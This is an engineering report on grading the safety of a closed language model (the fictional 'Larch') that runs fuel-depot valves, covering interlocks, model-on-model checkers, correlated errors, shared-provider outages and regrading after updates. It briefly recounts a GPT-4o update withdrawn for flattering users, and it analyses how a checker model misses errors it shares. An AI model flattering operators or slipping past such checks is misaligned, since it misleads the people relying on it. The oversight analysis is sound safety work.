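The distinction between missing and sparse data may be the most practical part of the proposal. Data is missing when something goes wrong in collecting it. In Nagy's example, a sensor reports that a ship is moving at 1,000 knots, so the system discards the value and leaves the field blank. Data is sparse when everything works but there is nothing to report, as when a radar detects no target. At the depot, a smudged quantity is missing data, while an empty line for fuel additives may mean that the customer wants none. Larch should stop at the smudged quantity and accept the empty line, and the tests should include both cases.

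Nagy admits that nobody can predict how a model will behave on inputs outside the expected range, whatever it was trained on, and that people therefore cannot trust it there. This is a good reason for the depot's order form to reject anything unusual before it reaches Larch.

### When the evidence falls short

Suppose depot B runs 2,995 tests on a fair sample of its orders and Larch fails on 23. The depot wanted fewer than one failure in 1,000 orders, but Larch's failure rate is nearly eight in 1,000.

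More tests measure the same failure probability more precisely but do not lower it, so they help only when the result is promising but uncertain. In Zhao's invented example, a customer support service has an estimated failure probability of 1.8%, and its users require 95% confidence that the true value is below 2.5%. The upper limit of the estimate is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance, but it does not prove that the service is too unreliable either. A larger trial might show whether the service meets the requirement.

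Depot B would do better to narrow what it uses Larch for. If its order form sends orders in rare formats to a clerk, the failure probability for the rest falls to about 0.0027, which is still too high. If ordinary software also converts the units before Larch reads the order, all the remaining orders are routine and the failure probability is about 0.0001. Larch would then have about a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. The clerk would have to enter one order in twenty by hand, but that seems worthwhile.

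The form has to enforce the limit. MIL-STD-882E advises against relying only on signs, procedures and training to control a hazard that could cause a catastrophic or critical mishap, so a memo asking customers to use the standard form would not be enough. The depot would also have to test the conversion software, which engineers know how to do.

It could instead redesign the system so that an independent check catches Larch's mistakes, which may lower the grade as well as the risk.

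Even after a successful trial, the depot would have no analysis of Larch's design, so an official would have to accept a serious risk. This can be reasonable, because the official would have the trial's results, a list of the undone tasks, and evidence that the interlocks work, and could set a date to review the decision. But if every programme that uses a closed model at index 2 records the same serious risk for the same reason, acceptance may become a formality and officials may stop reading the details. They should ask each programme what it has learned about the model from its own tests, since that will differ even when the risk level is the same.

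Sometimes the right decision is to reject the model. The unmanned cargo truck has an index of 1, which requires a code analysis that nobody can do for Larch's weights. The truck's programme would have to ask an official to accept a high risk of killing someone, based on road tests that could not show fatal errors to be rare enough. Nagy's first question, why AI is better than conventional software for the job, is also harder to answer here, because the truck needs to steer and brake, and most of a general-purpose model's abilities are irrelevant to that. Unless the programme can add protection that works in time or find a smaller job for Larch, it should use something else.

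## Lowering a grade with independent checks and limited permissions

The integrator of a closed model decides what the model may do and which checks the model's output must pass before it reaches a machine. These decisions determine the software control category, so they can lower a grade even though the integrator cannot change the model's weights.

MIL-STD-882E ranks the ways of reducing a risk by how well they work. The best is to choose a design that removes the hazard. Next are design changes that make the mishap less severe or less likely, followed by engineered devices that interrupt it, and then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. The same reasoning gives an order for language models, from strongest to weakest:

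1. Remove the dangerous action from the model's permissions.
2. Put a conventional interlock between the model's output and the action.
3. Add an independent checker that judges the output.
4. Require a person to confirm each action.
5. Rely on the model's own refusals.

### Removing the action

The fuel depot could give Larch an account that can read orders and prepare requests but cannot open valves. The control system would then reject any command from Larch to open one. A prompt telling Larch not to open valves would not be enough. Similarly, MIL-STD-882E does not allow a programme to record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings given to people.

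The depot can also limit permissions more finely, for instance by letting Larch close valves but not open them. The analysts still have to examine the permissions that remain, because closing a valve quickly at full flow can send a pressure surge through the pipe and burst it.

Restricting which equipment the model can reach may lower the severity, which can reduce the grade more than an interlock does. Suppose Larch controls only the vehicle-washing tanks, where the worst credible mishap is an overflow that ruins $150,000 of stores. That mishap is marginal, so the index is 3 even if nothing can stop Larch in time. The fuel valves have an index of 2 even with all their interlocks.

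### The fuel valves in six designs

The worst credible mishap in each of these designs is a fatal fire, so only the control category changes.

| Design | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Larch opens valves, and nothing can stop a spill in time | 1 | 1 |
| Larch opens valves, and a float switch closes the inlet when the tank is nearly full | 2 | 1 |
| A conventional controller must approve each request, and redundant devices cover every listed hazard | 3 | 2 |
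| Larch tells an operator which valve to open, with no other protection | 2 | 1 |
| Larch tells an operator which valve to open, with redundant devices for every listed hazard | 3 | 2 |
| Larch suggests which order to handle first, and the operator takes the tank and quantity from the order itself | 4 | 3 |

The float switch in the second design leaves the index at 1, but it is still worth fitting because it makes a spill less likely.

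Changing Larch from a controller to an adviser does not by itself lower the grade. If the operator opens whichever valve Larch names, a wrong answer has much the same effect as a wrong command. The index falls to 3 only in the last design, where the operator no longer depends on Larch for the tank or the quantity. A poor suggestion might still contribute to a spill in that design, but preventing the spill does not depend on someone noticing that the suggestion is poor.

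The notes on category 3 in MIL-STD-882E also assume redundant sources of safety-significant information. To meet this condition, a controller needs its own level sensors. If it got the tank levels from Larch, it would approve a bad request whenever Larch had misread the level.

### The checker needs a grade too

If a component meant to prevent a mishap fails, the mishap can happen. MIL-STD-882E therefore lets analysts class an item as safety-critical because it mitigates a catastrophic or critical hazard, even if it could never cause one. NASA's software engineering handbook likewise counts software as safety-critical if it controls or mitigates a hazard, limits the damage, or detects and corrects a hazardous state.

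Suppose the depot adds a second language model, Alder, which compares each of Larch's requests with the original order. If the conventional controller and redundant devices are still in place to stop a request that Alder wrongly approves, Alder is in category 3 and has an index of 2. If the depot removes the controller and lets Alder release commands to the valves, with only the float switch left to stop a wrong one, Alder is in category 2 and has an index of 1. Both models would then need a design analysis that nobody could do.

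A conventional controller also needs a grade, but it only has to check a few conditions, such as free space and fuel type, and engineers can analyse and test all of its code. A good interlock therefore moves the most demanding work from the model to this simpler controller.

### Human confirmation and the model's refusals

Human confirmation justifies a lower category only if the operator, like the workshop's inspectors, has enough time and a source of information other than Larch. The operator also needs the authority to reject a request. If the screen shows only Larch's summary and an "approve" button, the operator has nothing to compare the summary with, and the confirmation is nominal. Service records can reveal this problem. At Depot B, which handles unusual orders, the expected number of failures is about 76 in 10,000 orders. If its operators approved 10,000 requests and rejected two,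 they were probably missing nearly all of Larch's mistakes. Category 3 also requires redundant protections, and even a careful operator provides only one.

Larch's own refusals should not lower the category. The same weights produce both the request and the decision to refuse, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Providers also train models to refuse mainly requests that look harmful, and an order with the wrong tank number looks normal.

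### Layers of protection

Many developers call the controls around a model "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces the paper *AI Guardrails*, asks whether this view of risk control is too simple and looks to safety engineering for something more specific. According to McDermid and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the white paper, it proposes a way to define layers of protection for general-purpose AI so that safety does not depend on a single control.

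No single guardrail stops every hazard, so an engineer who layers them has to know which hazard each one stops and what it needs in order to work. Suppose diesel is about to go into a tank of jet fuel, as in the tank 7 mix-up, but this time because the depot's tank list is out of date.

| Layer | What it relies on | Does it stop the diesel? |
|---|---|---|
| Larch queries doubtful orders | The order and the tank list | No |
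| Alder compares the request with the order | The order and the tank list | No |
| The controller checks the fuel type | The tank list | No |
| The float switch closes the inlet | The level in the tank | No, it only prevents overfilling |
| Diesel and jet fuel have separate pipes | The layout of the pipes | Yes |

One outdated list defeats three of the depot's five layers of protection, and only the separate pipes, which remove the hazard, prevent the mixing. A safety report could still truthfully say that the depot has five layers.

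McDermid and colleagues also suggest how a developer might set targets for incidents too severe to allow even once. The developer could count each time a safeguard has to act, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was harmed. The depot, for example, could record every request that the controller blocks. A sudden increase would warn of a problem while the other layers were still working.

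### Common-cause failure

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities tell analysts to look for sufficient "AND-gate" protection. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins failures that must all happen before the event above them can occur. At the depot, for example, a tank overflows only if Larch requests too much fuel, the controller approves the request, and the float switch fails.

Multiplying the probabilities of these failures gives the probability that they all happen together only if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several components fail at about the same time, as when a flood disables two pumps. In a common-mode failure, components fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design.

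A demand is an occasion on which a channel has to work. If two channels each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.

If 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each channel also fails by itself with a probability of 0.009, and the chance that both do so on the same demand is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or about one joint failure in 925 demands. That is nearly 11 times the rate calculated for independent channels, and shared failures account for more than 90% of the total.

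| Arrangement | All channels fail together about once in |
|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared failures | 10,000 demands |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 5,050 demands |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | 925 demands |
| Three channels, 10% of failures shared by all three | 1,000 demands |

A third channel hardly helps if it has the same weakness as the other two. Reducing the shared failures from 10% to 1% helps far more. For the depot, this might mean giving the controller its own power supply and data source instead of buying another checker.

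### How often language models make the same errors

Engineers found long before language models that separately written programs can fail together. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program and the system compares their results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. A few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures. Hatton later showed that using several versions can make a system more reliable even if they are not independent.

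*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

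Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and architectures. Two more accurate models may still fail together less often, because each makes fewer mistakes, but an engineer should not expect their remaining mistakes to be independent.

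Random choice is a weak baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often the two would choose the same wrong answer by chance.

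They also measured how differently each pair of models writes, using answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They tested how well a compression program could use patterns in one model's text to shorten the other's. Correlated failure was above chance even among the pairs that differed most. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, which is 48% lower. Differences in what the answers meant had almost no effect on correlated failure.

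This is encouraging for buyers choosing a second model, because it suggests that some pairs are better than others and that buyers can compare pairs without seeing the models' weights. But the relationship is modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models may also have outvoted stronger ones, so a vote among a few well-chosen models could still help.

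Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research, and because an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

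These studies show that an integrator cannot assume two models are independent just because they have different names and owners. None of the studies used valve requests, though, and their percentages are not equivalent to the 10% in the common-cause calculation.

### Using one model to check another

A second model can check the first by judging its answer. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Judges often overrated models from their own provider even more.

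McDermid and colleagues think that using one AI to vouch for another is prone to common-mode failure unless the two are different models with different training data. Two versions of Larch, one with extra training and one connected to a document library, could share the limitations of the underlying model. Labels such as "cross-family" also need checking, because *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) places a base model and its further-trained version in different families.

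Alder could instead read each order without seeing Larch's request, and ordinary software could compare the two results. Any difference would stop the transfer, so the danger is that both models name the same wrong valve. The depot can measure how often this happens. Suppose each model fails on 30 of 3,000 test orders. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on about 30 × 30 ÷ 3,000 = 0.3 orders. If both fail on three, they fail together about ten times as often as they would if the failures were independent. Three cases give only a rough estimate, so the depot would need a larger trial before relying on it.

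*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study on medical images, describes a useful test for a checker that judges answers. The researchers gave each checking model wrong answers from itself and from other models, without revealing which model had produced them. They compared how often it accepted each kind, adjusting for the tendency of some checkers to accept more answers in general. The depot could run the same test with Larch's known mistakes.

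False alarms can also make a check less useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models looked for errors in AI-generated work. Only about 28% of the errors they reported were real when the checker was a different model from the one that produced the work, and about 25% when it was the same model. The different models also labelled more than half of their false alarms "major" or "critical", so operators could not safely use those labels to decide which alarms to ignore. If most of Alder's warnings at the depot were false, operators might soon start approving requests without reading them.

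Alder could still be worth having, since even a checker that shares some of Larch's weaknesses will catch some of its mistakes. The depot can include those catches when it estimates how often a wrong request reaches the controller. It should not count Alder as one of the redundant, independent protections that category 3 requires unless tests on the depot's own orders support doing so. If the depot has to choose between Alder and a controller with its own sensors, it should buy the controller.

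## Counting the risk when many integrations share one model

Integration grading covers one system at a time. A fuel depot can test whether Larch and Alder fail together on its own orders, but it cannot tell how many other organisations would be in trouble on a day when Larch goes wrong, and that number would not affect its grade. If thousands of integrators each find a modest risk and accept it, someone still has to estimate the combined risk and decide whether it justifies a demanding grade for the model itself.

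### One item or a fleet

The software criticality index leaves out likelihood, so one crane and 500 identical cranes have the same index. MIL-STD-882E's general risk table accounts for the number of items, because most of its probability levels have two descriptions, one for a single item and one for a fleet or inventory. A "remote" mishap, for example, is unlikely in the life of one item, but the owner of a fleet can reasonably expect to see it. According to a note in the standard's guidance, programmes should define the size of the fleet.

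Suppose 3,000 integrations use the same version of Larch for safety-related work. Each sends it 200 requests a day, and Larch fails dangerously once per million requests on average. Other protections stop 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, and the remaining one kills somebody.

| | One integration | All 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 200 | 600,000 |
| Requests a year | 73,000 | 219 million |
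| Dangerous failures a year | 0.073, or one in about 14 years | 219 |
| Fatal mishaps a year | 0.00073, or one in about 1,370 years | About 2.2 |

An official might reasonably accept a risk of one death in 1,370 years at a single depot. If 3,000 officials make the same decision, together they have accepted about two deaths a year without any of them seeing that figure.

The risk level also depends on the unit a programme uses to calculate its mishap rate. The Department of Defense lets programmes count mishaps per missile firing, flight hour, system or year of service, among other measures. The same facts about Larch can produce three different risk levels under the example ranges that the department's guidance gives for each probability level.

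| Exposure | Expected fatal mishaps | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.00000001 | Improbable | Medium |
| One integration for a year | 0.00073 | Remote | Serious |
| All 3,000 integrations for a year | 2.2 | Frequent | High |

Programmes must document the numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer can at least see which exposure they chose. A reviewer learns little from a claim that a mishap is "improbable" per request without also knowing how many requests there are.

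A fleet of cranes has a programme manager who can add up the risk across the fleet. Larch's 3,000 integrations are not a fleet in the usual sense, because they belong to different organisations and have different hazards. They are also not a "system of systems", which the department defines as interdependent systems that are related or connected to provide a given capability. The standard therefore has the right idea, but nobody is responsible for applying it to these integrations.

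### The same average on a worse day

Giving each integrator a separate model would change when dangerous failures happen, but would not reduce their average number. If 3,000 different models each failed once in a million requests, the expected total would still be 219 dangerous failures a year.

With separate models that fail independently, there would be 0.6 failures on an average day, and five or more would occur on the same day only about once in seven years. Suppose instead that all the integrations share Larch, which has no dangerous failures for 364 days. On the remaining day, the provider releases a faulty version that fails on about one request in 2,740. That produces 219 failures, spread over roughly 211 integrations.

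Each integrator's expected number of failures is still 0.073 a year, and in both cases about 93% of integrators would have no failures that year. No integrator could tell from its own records which case it was in. But if 200 depots have emergencies on the same day, they may compete for the same fire crews and replacement valves.

A simultaneous failure can also change the severity. The $150,000 overflow of one depot's vehicle-washing tanks is a marginal mishap with an index of 3, and 100 such overflows scattered over twenty years would be 100 marginal mishaps. If one faulty version of Larch causes the overflow at 100 depots on the same day, the loss is $15 million, which is in the catastrophic range. Because a mishap can be a series of events, an analyst who treated a ministry's depots as one system could count those overflows as a single catastrophic mishap and give the function an index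 of 1.

So modest grades for individual integrations can add up to a demanding grade for the model they share, but only for failures with a common origin. These are common-cause failures that affect several organisations at once, instead of several protections inside one system.

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because pooled reports reveal a fault sooner and the provider can correct it once for everyone. If Larch's failure rate rose tenfold, the 3,000 integrators together would see about six dangerous failures a day, while a single integrator would wait an average of 16 months for its first.

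### What research on monoculture has measured

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most research on it concerns hiring, lending and similar decisions about people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one member. This can happen without an unusual shock. If one employer overlooks a good applicant, a second employer using the same algorithm will probably repeat the mistake, whereas one using a different method may notice the applicant.

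*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced a measure of harm to individuals called outcome homogenisation. It is the observed rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would reject the same good applicant 0.1% of the time. If the observed rate is 1%, outcome homogenisation is 10.

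The researchers tested CLIP, which handles images, and RoBERTa, which handles text, and found that sharing a foundation model (a model that developers adapt to many tasks) did not always make systems fail the same people more often. They had expected that it would. Both models are small and old compared with current ones, so the result doesn't establish whether the same is true of Larch. It does show that engineers should measure shared failures before assuming them.

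*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) extended the work from experimental models to systems already in use. It draws attention to people whom every available model fails, since switching to another model would not help them.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of one language model make the same mistakes. Agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The margin of error was more than five points, so this difference may be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that using ten agents improved accuracy.

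Two papers from 2026 question how much to conclude from such results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* points out that models can agree "too much" only relative to an expected level of agreement, which the analyst chooses. For example, if one in twenty fuel orders is illegible, any set of models will fail together on those orders, regardless of who made the models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* doubts that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and finds that arguments about how much control people have over their outcomes can count for or against monoculture. It also warns against relying on a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop.

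These studies apply only partly to safety grading. They examine whether many systems fail the same person or get the same question wrong, but Larch's integrations mostly receive different questions. A misread tank number at the depot is therefore weak evidence about the ward's alarms. Still, if Larch misunderstands people with a particular accent, a soldier with that accent may be at risk beside the crane, the parts lift and any other machine that takes spoken orders. But the better reason to worry about 3,000 integrations is that they depend on the same releases and often on the same servers.

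### When a provider's service stops

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, its coding assistant Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models all failed at once. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down*, people reported problems from the United States, Europe, India and Australia, and outside applications that depended on the interface also failed. The outage was OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days. More than 3,000 people reported it to one tracking service, though that count is a poor measure of how many people were affected.

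The outage lasted two to three hours. The Slovenian news report *Globalni izpad ChatGPT-ja* put the start at about 11:00 Central European time and full recovery just after 13:00, while a tracking service quoted by International Business Times recorded recovery about an hour later. Neither report gave a cause.

OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes a different outage, which lasted about three and a half hours and at its worst made 75% of ChatGPT requests fail. Maintenance on one database caused both of its read replicas (copies that answer queries) to fail at the same time. The service that checked the identity of users and programs across all of OpenAI's systems used this database, so requests failed even though nothing was wrong with the models.

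An outage like this would affect the depot, the ward and the letter office at the same time. The office would wait, the depot would be safe if its controller closes the inlet valve whenever Larch stops responding, and the ward would be safe if its nurses can go back to the bedside alarms. Each integrator can test its own fallback but may not know that others plan to use the same fallback. If several hundred integrations switch to a second provider at once, that provider may be overloaded. An integrator that runs Larch on its own servers avoids the provider's outages, but a fault in the weights would still affect it.

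### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum grade for widely used models | Some safety work on the model, whichever integrations use it | May burden harmless uses or demand impossible analysis |
| Register of safety-related integrations | Someone can add up the exposure and warn the right people | Integrators may not report, and some uses are secret |
| Staged releases | A bad version reaches few integrations before the provider stops it | Rare faults take a long time to appear |
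| Several suppliers | One bad release or outage affects fewer integrations | More models to test, and some faults are common to all |

Staged release works well against gross faults. Suppose Larch's provider sends each new version to 30 of the 3,000 integrations for a day before the rest get it. Those 30 make 6,000 requests that day, and the faulty version in the example would fail on about two of them, with an 89% chance of at least one failure. If the integrators report a failure and the provider stops the release that evening, there are about two failures instead of 219.

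A version that is only ten times worse than usual is much harder to catch, because the 30 integrations would take about 17 days, on average, to produce one dangerous failure. The choice of integrations also matters, because 30 offices that use the model to write letters would never send it a valve request.

Using several suppliers reduces the number of failures on the worst day without changing the average. If three providers each served 1,000 integrations, and each released one equally faulty version a year, there would be three days with 73 failures instead of one with 219. This benefit depends on the three models having different faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found closely correlated forecasting errors in models from three companies, and suggests that overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs may be responsible. Using several suppliers therefore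 protects better against outages and bad releases than against errors that all the models learned from the same web pages. The protection against outages can also disappear if the suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company.

A register would take less work than the other remedies and would make them more effective. It would list each safety-related integration with its model version, its index, its fallback and a person to contact. The provider could keep the register for ordinary customers, but the defence ministry would have to keep the one for classified systems and pass on only what the provider needs to know.

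### Critical third parties in finance

Financial regulators already supervise suppliers because so many firms depend on them. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee jointly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as the relevant companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which came under oversight on 13 July 2026. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The Treasury expects the total to stay small.

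A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, especially during major incidents. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists further duties, including scenario tests and phased incident reports. Oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Designating a supplier removes no duties from its customers, so a bank is still responsible for managing its own suppliers and planning for their failure.

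The European Union has a similar scheme under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Its regulators designated 19 suppliers in 2025, starting from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. These registers are a useful precedent for a register of integrations, because the regulators had to find out which firms depended on which suppliers before they could decide which suppliers were critical. UK firms will have to report more detail about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

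Neither scheme has yet designated a company whose main business is AI models. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). In the EU, the official who directs joint oversight said on 2 December that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no date (CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). In July, EU supervisors issued a statement on the most advanced AI models, which set out what they expect from financial firms but put no new legal duties on the models' providers, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *Frontier AI And DORA*.

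Designation does not prevent outages. Google Cloud and Microsoft were both on the EU's list when they had outages in October and November 2026, and Microsoft's lasted 24 hours. Nobody can say whether outages would have been longer or more frequent without oversight. Cost is another difficulty. When the UK regulators consulted on their rules, suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information from suppliers. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators are still deciding how to recover the cost of oversight and have asked for responses by 19 January 2027.

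These schemes treat a supplier as critical because of how many important services depend on it, which is their most useful feature for a general-purpose model. The EU's systemic-risk grade for models starts instead from training computation. But a financial regulator's resilience checks would not show whether Larch can read a tank number, so each integration would still have to provide that evidence.

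### What a minimum grade should cover

Suppose a regulator decided that any model with 3,000 safety-related integrations must meet an index of 2. The required analysis would burden letter offices that use the same model, perhaps through higher prices or the loss of cheap features, without making anyone safer. Nobody knows how to do the design analysis for Larch's weights either, so the regulator would have to ban every widely used model or waive the requirement for all of them, and enough waivers would make the grade meaningless.

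An index of 4 would be a less demanding minimum. The Department of Defense intends this level to ensure that a programme identifies and tracks the relevant safety requirements. A provider could afford the safety-specific testing, but only the integrators could tell it what to test.

Both objections lose most of their force if the minimum covers only the properties that all the integrations share. Three would do most of the work:

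- **Version control.** The provider gives every version an identifier, including changes to filters and hidden instructions, and can restore the previous version quickly.
- **Notice of changes.** Integrators learn what will change and when, with enough time to test it or refuse it.
- **Incident reporting.** Integrators report dangerous failures to one place, and the provider warns everyone who runs the same version.

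Conventional software can handle all of this, so engineers can inspect and test it without understanding the model's weights. The letter office would have no extra work. The provider would have some added cost, but it already needs much of the same infrastructure to run its service.

The trigger should be how many integrations with an index of 1 to 3 depend on the same model, rather than how many users the model has. Two hundred depots add mishaps to the total, while a million letter tools, each with an index of 5, add none.

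Models with downloadable weights need different treatment, because the provider may not know who runs them and cannot withdraw a faulty copy. But a downloaded model doesn't change until its owner installs a new one, so a bad release is less likely to reach every integration on the same day. The harder problem is telling those owners about a fault someone else has found. A defence ministry could solve this for its own systems by keeping a register, without waiting for a financial-style regulator. It could also write the three duties into its contracts with any provider willing to accept them.

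## Regrading after the provider updates the model

Suppose Larch's provider releases version 5 and announces that it will withdraw version 4 in six months. Each integrator must check whether its grade has changed and whether its evidence is out of date, and the two answers may differ. At the fuel depot, a spill could kill workers whichever version reads the orders, and the same controller approves each request, so the index stays at 2. But the depot ran all 2,995 of its tests on version 4, so they do not show how often version 5 will misread an order.

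An update seldom changes severity, because the systems still involve the same fuel, rotor bolts and patients. It is more likely to change authority. If version 5 can run code and call other programs by default, the letter tool may be able to reach systems that version 4 could not, so the office has to check that the tool's index is still 5.

Expired evidence can also change a grade. The technicians' assistant has an index of 2 partly because inspectors catch at least 97% of wrong torque values, and the safety engineer measured that rate with errors copied from version 4. Suppose version 5 makes half as many errors, but they are more plausible, such as the correct value for an older variant of the same aircraft. Until the engineer repeats the trial, the workshop can't count the inspector as a protection, so the index is 1, a stricter grade, even though version 5 is more accurate.

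### How much an update can change behaviour

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, reports the best-known measurements, which compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first draft, the share of prime numbers that GPT-4 identified correctly fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the model had changed how it guessed rather than lost an ability. The draft also reported that much less of GPT-4's code ran as delivered. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors.

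This criticism is fair if the question is whether GPT-4 became less capable, but an integrator needs to know whether the updated model still works in their system. If the depot's controller accepts only a bare valve number and version 5 puts a polite sentence before it, the controller will reject every request. Zhao cites the 2023 comparison when he argues that a reliability claim should identify the version it covers.

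In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company's automated tests and its trials with users had looked good, although some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. A model like this would be dangerous at the depot if it agreed with an operator who had the wrong tank in mind.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Announces GPT-5.5 System Updates and Plans to Retire Older AI Models*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes a 2026 upgrade to GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI wanted its answers to be more accurate and shorter, with fewer bullet points. A program that reads its data from the bullet points might stop working, even though most people would welcome the change.

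These cases show that behaviour can change, but they don't show how often an update makes a safety function worse. The depot has to measure that for its own function.

### From a notice to a decision

The integrator can handle every update with the same six steps.

1. Detect the change. Somebody should read the provider's notices, such as OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of updates to the interface that other companies' software uses. The depot should also run a fixed set of orders every morning, in case the provider changes something without announcing it. If a change makes Larch fail on one order in 100, a set of 200 orders has an 87% chance of revealing it. If Larch fails on one order in 1,000, the chance is only 18%, and running the same orders again the next day adds little.

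2. Identify what changed. It could be the weights, the provider's hidden instructions, the filters, the tools, the speed, or the way the model handles context (how much text it can take in and what it drops when there is too much). Zhao separates changes in the service from changes in how people use it and changes in how testers judge it. If the depot uses a second model to mark test answers, an update to that model can alter the measured failure rate even though Larch is the same.

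3. Trace the change to functions and assumptions of use. The table below gives a starting point.

4. Rerun the tests that the change affects, and compare the two versions order by order. Suppose both versions fail on 23 of depot B's 2,995 test orders. Version 4 always got the quantity wrong, and the controller blocked the request because the tank had too little room. Version 5 sometimes fails to request that the inlet close, which only the float switch would catch. The failure rate is the same, but version 5 is more dangerous.

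5. Decide what to do. The depot can keep the grade and accept the new version, regrade the function, restrict what the model does, or roll back to the old version.

6. Record the decision. The record needs the version, what changed, the test results, the undone tasks, the person who accepted the risk, and a review date. Zhao's sample record for a customer support service also lists the changes that would require an earlier review.

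| What changed | Effect on the grade | Evidence that expires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Usually none directly | All tests of the model's answers, and any check measured against its old mistakes |
| Hidden instructions or filters | None, unless a blocked answer creates a new hazard | Tests of refusals, wording and format |
| Context handling | Usually none | Tests with long orders or manuals |
| Tools | Stricter if a tool gives the model more authority over equipment | The list of permissions, and every claim that depends on it |
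| Speed | Stricter if people or devices no longer have time to step in | Timing tests |

Speed is easy to overlook because a slower model may give better answers. If version 4 ranked the ward's alarms in one second and version 5 takes eight, a nurse may reach the right patient too late. The ward's index is already 1, so the grade cannot become stricter, but the hospital still has to reject the update or make the new version faster.

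The amount of work should depend on the grade.

| Index | What triggers a review | What to do before using the new version | If it fails, or time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any change, including server settings | Repeat every test and analysis of the function, and have an official accept any remaining risk again | Stay on the old version or stop using the model for this function |
| 2 | Any change in the table above | Repeat every test of the function, recheck every assumption, and have an official accept the undone tasks again | Roll back, or give the work to a person |
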